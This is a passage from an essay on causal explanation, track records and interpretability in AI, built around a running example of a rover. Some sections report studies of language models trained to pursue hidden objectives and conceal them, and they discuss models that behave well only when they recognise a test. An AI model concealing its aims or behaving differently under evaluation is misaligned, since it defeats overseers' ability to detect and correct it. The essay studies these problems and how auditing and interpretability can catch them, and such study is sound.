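In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock reply to the related worry that their account makes causation subjective. They say that the causal model is the objective core, and that norms come in only when we use it to decide what counts as an actual cause. Lewis would keep norms out of causation altogether. If different people attribute a car crash to a bald tyre, a drunk driver and the driver's bad upbringing, he thinks that all three are causes and that people disagree only about which matters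 most for their purposes, such as finding the cause that is easiest to fix or the one that deserves blame.

For the rover, the two views have much the same practical implication, which is that an explanation should state what the route depended on separately from any claim about what was abnormal. Suppose the makers add an instruction to the manual never to let the battery fall below 40%. The low battery now breaks a norm, so it becomes a stronger cause and the failure starts to look like the operator's fault, even though the sensor, the rule and the wet slope are the same as before.

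### Avoiding a failure and reproducing it

After a rare failure, engineers want to prevent it from happening again, but they may also want to reproduce it to study it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* that these two aims need different explanations.

The main example is a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles. The causal model has one variable for whether each obstacle is present and another for whether the car has the same crash. A *sufficient explanation* is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. A *necessary explanation* is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original track changes the outcome.

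In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't help, because 1, 5 and 6 are still there. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents the crash, but a track with only those two doesn't reproduce it. (Removing obstacle 6, which the car hits, also prevents the crash, but this isn't very informative.)

The same thing can happen with the rover. Suppose its sensor is both frosty and dusty, and assume for now that either condition alone always makes it read dry. The ground is wet throughout.

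| Frost | Dust | Battery | Reading | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25% | Dry | Slope |
| No | Yes | 25% | Dry | Slope |
| Yes | No | 25% | Dry | Slope |
| No | No | 25% | Wet | Flat road |
| Yes | Yes | 60% | Dry | Flat road |

Removing the frost and the dust prevents the failure, but restoring both isn't enough to reproduce it, because the failure also requires a battery level between 10% and 39%. Conversely, knowing which conditions reproduce the failure may not show an engineer how to prevent it. Frost, wet ground and a low battery reproduce it, so the engineer might fit a heater to melt the frost, but the dust would still send the rover up the wet slope.

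An extra obstacle can prevent a crash by making a car steer away from the obstacle it would have hit. If this never happened, a complete list of either sufficient or necessary explanations would be enough to work out the other kind, as with hitting sets. Because extra obstacles can prevent crashes, a sufficient explanation doesn't guarantee a crash when other obstacles are present. The definition tests it only with all of them removed. Removing the obstacles in a necessary explanation might just lead the car to hit something else, because the definition requires only that the car avoid this particular crash.

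Checking every set of obstacles takes many simulations. Yaacov and colleagues instead try 50 random changes, use the results to estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility, and then remove the most responsible obstacles first. On tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles, this method took fewer simulations than an exhaustive search in every setting, but the number fell from 442 to 161 in one setting and only from 340 to 324 in another.

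They also used necessary explanations to search for a small change to the track that would avoid the crash, moving only the obstacles in the explanation. With 400 simulations per crash, this method produced tracks closer to the original than two other methods did in almost every setting. It also succeeded more often than either of them on the harder of the two simulators.

Yaacov and colleagues assume that the same track always leads to the same outcome. If the frosty sensor errs only by chance, both aims can be met only partly. Melting the frost cuts the chance of a false reading from 20% to 1% but doesn't rule one out, and a false reading isn't guaranteed even if the frost, wet ground and low battery are all recreated. An engineer would need 14 trips under those recreated conditions to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, compared with 299 without the frost. Identifying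 the frost as a cause therefore saves 285 trips, even though the failure is still unlikely on any one trip.

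## Whether one kind of answer can replace another

Knowing that frost made the rover's sensor read dry doesn't show how often this will happen again. Counting the false readings would not have identified frost as the cause. Yet some philosophers argue that a system with a good enough track record needs no explanation, and many people hope that a good explanation can replace testing.

### A good record instead of an explanation

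In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) compares AI systems with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors were right to prescribe both because the drugs demonstrably helped. But plausible theories about the body have sometimes led doctors to persist with treatments that didn't help. London concludes that we should ask for evidence that a medical AI system is accurate and reliable at a specific task, not for an explanation of how it works internally.

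Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, asks what people want an interpretable system for. If they are worried about discrimination, for example, they can examine the training data and compare the results for different groups. On this view, looking inside the system is only one way to reach such goals, and often not the best.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ground the argument in the theory of knowledge. A doctor can be justified in believing an output if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the process. The evidence of reliability includes verification and validation, robustness tests, expert judgement and the system's history of use. They add that a justified belief doesn't settle whether the doctor should act on it, which is partly an ethical question.

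In its simplest form, the argument has three premises:

1. People want an explanation in order to decide whether to rely on a system.
2. A good record is enough to decide that.
3. The system will be working in conditions like those in which it earned the record.

### When conditions change

Buijsman (2022), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, notes that an AI system is typically reliable over some range of inputs and unreliable over all possible inputs, so whether it counts as reliable depends on the range chosen. Buijsman suggests measuring reliability over inputs similar to the one at hand. This is sensible, but it requires someone to know which similarities matter.

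Suppose the rover always sets out with its battery between 10% and 39%, and a bench test shows that its sensor misreads wet ground one time in a hundred. In a desert where the ground is wet on one trip in a thousand, the rover will take a wet slope about once in 100,000 trips. It has about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 trips there without a failure. In a valley where the ground is wet on three trips in ten, it will fail on three trips in every thousand, which is 300 times the desert rate.

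An engineer couldn't predict this from the desert record alone. But an engineer who also knows that the route depends on the reading, and not on the ground itself, can see that the share of wet trips matters. The engineer can measure that share in the valley and multiply it by the sensor's error rate, without waiting for the rover to fail. Measurement is still necessary, but the engineer knows from the explanation which measurement to repeat.

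The comparison with aspirin is weakest when conditions change. People's bodies respond to aspirin much as they did a century ago, whereas a hospital may buy a new scanner or a company may update its model. London's demand for evidence on a specific task partly addresses this, but someone still has to decide when the task has changed enough to need new evidence. An explanation can also be wrong about whether it has. London's warning about plausible theories applies to any untested explanation, though an engineer can test the rover's by changing the reading.

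Even in unchanged conditions, a track record supports only a limited kind of reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) observes that someone who always follows an AI because of its past performance can't do better than the AI alone. To improve on it, a person has to know when to overrule it. For example, automatic exposure usually works, but experienced photographers know to overrule it in snow, where it can go wrong.

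### A record without catastrophes

In August 2026, Anthropic had to judge how likely its models were to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning aims that their developers did not intend. Part of the argument in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that experience with earlier models suggests that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the current ones. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

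Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

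The reason for a good record affects how long it is likely to last. A rover whose motor is too weak to climb has a perfect record on wet slopes, but that record is no reason to trust its rule once someone fits a stronger motor. Similarly, if models have caused no catastrophe because they are not capable enough, their record is little evidence of how more capable ones will behave.

A year earlier, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers also agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low partly because the models' capabilities were limited, a reason that gets weaker as models improve. They warned that the evaluations could miss some misaligned reasoning. In a third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk from AI that automates AI research, the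 reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Better tests are part of the answer, as someone who prefers records to explanations might argue, since METR's complaint was largely about detection. But a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will build up the same record as one that always behaves well. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is optimising for. If they are right, behavioural tests alone can't settle whether a model is aligned, though today's interpretability methods may not be able to either.

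### What a record leaves out

A record measures success at a stated objective. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need explanations when they can't fully state what they want. Suppose the rover's makers score it on speed and on keeping off wet slopes, but forget that birds nest on the slope in spring. The rover could get a perfect score while crushing eggs. Anyone who reads the rover's three lines can see that nothing in them would keep it away from a nest.

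Doshi-Velez and Kim think a system doesn't need an explanation if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested the solution so thoroughly in practice that they trust it. Their examples include sorting mail by postcode and avoiding collisions between aircraft. London could accept this, so part of the disagreement is about how many AI systems meet either condition.

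People affected by a decision may also want something other than reasons to rely on the model. Suppose a bank's model is right about 98% of loan applicants. A refused applicant can't tell from this figure whether the model was right about her, whether her file contains a mistake, or what she could change before applying again. Comparing groups, as Krishnan proposes, would help the bank find discrimination, but she would learn nothing from it about her own refusal.

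Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the decision and not on the kind of system that makes it. Many decisions don't need one. For those that do, Robbins thinks a good track record can't replace an explanation, and people should not leave the decision to an opaque system. The catch is that people who already know which considerations would justify a decision could write them into an ordinary program without machine learning. This doesn't seem to hold for cases such as medical images, where a doctor may know that the shape of a shadow matters but be unable to write a rule for recognising it.

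### An explanation instead of a test

An explanation can serve as a check only if it identifies what the system actually relied on, the person notices when that is a bad reason, and the quality of the reason is a good guide to whether the answer is right.

The best-known evidence in favour comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They showed 27 students of machine learning its answers for ten photographs. It got eight right, but called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw which parts of the images had influenced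 the answers, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

That is a large change, although the study had no comparison group that saw the photographs again without explanations. The fault was also unusually easy to spot, because snow is visible and has a name, and two of the ten photographs were practically a test for it. Anyone who suspected snow could confirm it by collecting more pictures of huskies in winter.

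A *saliency map* is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered to an image classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random numbers, which erased what the networks had learned and should have changed the maps completely. Some methods passed this test, but with some popular ones the maps hardly changed. Those maps could look convincing while showing little about what the network had learned.

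*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reports that saliency maps could reveal that a classifier relied on the background, but could not clearly identify mislabelled training examples. When people had to decide whether a model was defective, they relied mostly on its predictions rather than the maps. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on misleading signals and tested whether explanation methods would help a user who didn't know which signal to look for. The methods did badly, especially when the signal had no location to highlight, as with a slight blur. Some methods also indicated that a model relied on a misleading signal when it did not.

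Other kinds of explanation can find some of these faults. *Influence functions* estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, and Orgad and colleagues cite work from 2017 that used them to find mislabelled examples. So the choice of method matters, and people are most likely to choose well when they already have some idea of what is wrong.

### Searching for a planted objective

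A team of experts with plenty of time may do better than a person glancing at a highlighted image. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model at Anthropic to do whatever it believed would be rated highly by *reward models*, the programs that score answers during training. Its training data included fictional documents describing what these programs supposedly score highly. As a result, the model did odd things, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and concealed the reason.

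Four teams had three days to investigate the model without being told its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and failed. This is better evidence than the husky study, because the teams didn't know what they were looking for. But the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show how much looking inside the model contributed.

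*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor to that work, suggests that looking inside a model may contribute less than one would expect. It contains 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent audited them with different sets of tools. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only examine behaviour, particularly those in which another model writes varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent.

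These studies can count successes because the researchers planted the faults. In an ordinary audit, nobody knows whether there is a fault to find, so the meaning of a clean result depends on how often the auditors find faults that exist. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the auditors never raise a false alarm. A clean audit lowers that chance to about 3% if they find three-quarters of hidden objectives, but only to about 8% if they find a fifth. Someone therefore has to measure an explanation method's reliability before it can serve as a check. Three successes out of four is too small a sample for this, and objectives that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones.

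An explanation can still be useful after a test has found a fault because, as Orgad and colleagues point out, standard evaluations detect failures but don't show where they come from or how to fix them. They propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads people to take useful actions they would not otherwise have taken. The research doesn't always meet this standard. On one benchmark they cite, instructing or retraining a language model often changed its behaviour more effectively than methods based on interpretability.

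### Explanations that let people check the answer

An accurate explanation can leave a person unable to tell whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make decisions with an AI's advice only to the extent that it lets them verify that advice.

One example is an AI that says whether a maze has a way out. If it only answers "yes", a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws a path, the person can quickly confirm the answer by checking that the path doesn't cross a wall. If the path does cross a wall, the maze may still have another way out. In another example, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. The AI may have relied on exactly those words, but its answer is wrong, because the review ends by calling the film terrible.

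An AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. It can also give a bad reason for a right one, and someone who rejects the answer because of that reason will make a mistake. Even when the answer is wrong, rejecting it leaves the person to solve the problem from the beginning.

Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies, asking whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone.

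| Did the explanation allow verification? | Did better together | Unclear | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

In the three unclear cases, people working with the AI did better than either did alone, but this also happened when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the studies had reported their results. A prediction made in advance would be a stronger test, and they offer one. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI picks one as the nearest. They expect that drawing the path to that exit won't help people much, but that drawing the shortest path to each of the three will.

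The second drawing is in effect a contrastive explanation. Such a comparison cannot always show that a plan is the best one. If forcing a planner to use an alternative action leads to a better plan, the original was clearly not the best. But if the new plan is worse, the original may still not be the best, because the planner may have missed a better plan that uses that action. Similarly, people can see that one path in the maze is shorter than another, but it is harder to see that each is the shortest path to its exit.

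The degree timetable comes closest to having one answer that both explains a result and proves it. The solver's set of conflicting rules explains why Programming Fundamentals is in semester 2 rather than semester 4, and it also proves that semester 4 is impossible under those rules. A student can follow the argument and look up each rule. Being able to look up the rules is what helps the student, because GPT-4o's invented reason for avoiding semester 3 sounded much the same.

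"Because the sensor read dry" truly explains the rover's choice, but it does not let an operator verify that the slope is dry. A photograph of the slope might, although it explains nothing about the choice because the rover's rule does not use it. Fok and Weld accept this consequence. For a single decision, they think it matters less whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer than whether it helps someone check the answer. The path through the maze need not show how the AI found it. In these cases, people are checking evidence about the problem itself, which gives little support to the idea that an account of the *system's* reasoning can replace a test.

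An AI with a poor record can still help if its answers are easy enough to check. Fok and Weld imagine a person who can classify 80% of a set of images correctly, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose correct answers the person can always recognise. The person accepts the AI's correct answers, classifies the remaining images alone, and gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right.

Fok and Weld restrict their thesis to single decisions, and allow that explanations may help people learn about a task, debug a model or audit it. In the exercise study by Buçinca and colleagues, contrastive explanations made little difference to people's choices while the AI was advising them, as Fok and Weld would expect, but people who read them did better on their own afterwards. For many predictions, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, no explanation could allow full verification, because the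 outcome depends partly on things nobody can know yet.

### Proofs that explain little

A proof can be convincing without explaining why its conclusion is true. The count of 202 combinations proves that the rover never takes the slope on a wet reading, but it gives the reader only a list of cases. The reason is in the second line of the rule, which lets the rover take the slope only if the sensor reads dry. If a neural network drove the rover, a verifier might prove the same requirement, but the network would have no such line for the reader to consult.

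Mathematicians have argued about computer-assisted proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check well over a thousand cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston (1994), in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, thought the controversy arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know its result, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

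The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much more extreme example. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, its truth gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the expected number. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI. It came without a paper and consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

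Landymore (2026) writes in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Alpöge said that a version in ordinary language would run to about 60,000 pages, after first joking that it would be more than 250,000, and wrote, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Landymore reports that many mathematicians doubt that proofs like this are useful, because they hope to learn something from a proof that they can use to advance the field.

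For some purposes, people don't need to understand a proof. Mathematicians have published many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. If Lean verified a proof of the hypothesis, those theorems would hold whether or not anyone read the proof, and it would be no less certain if nobody understood it. People would still have to check that the statement in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is short.

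Understanding matters more when mathematicians want to know why the hypothesis holds for the zeta function but fails for a similar function. In 1936, Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that shares a central symmetry of the zeta function but has zeros off the line. Any correct proof must therefore use a property that the zeta function has and theirs lacks, because otherwise the same argument would prove something false about theirs. The 17 million lines must use such a property somewhere, but Lean's check that the proof is correct doesn't show where, or which other steps depend on it.

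Researchers can remove an assumption from a proof in Lean, run the checker again and see which steps fail, much as engineers test for vacuous passes. This would show what the proof depends on, but someone would still have to work out why those steps in particular matter.
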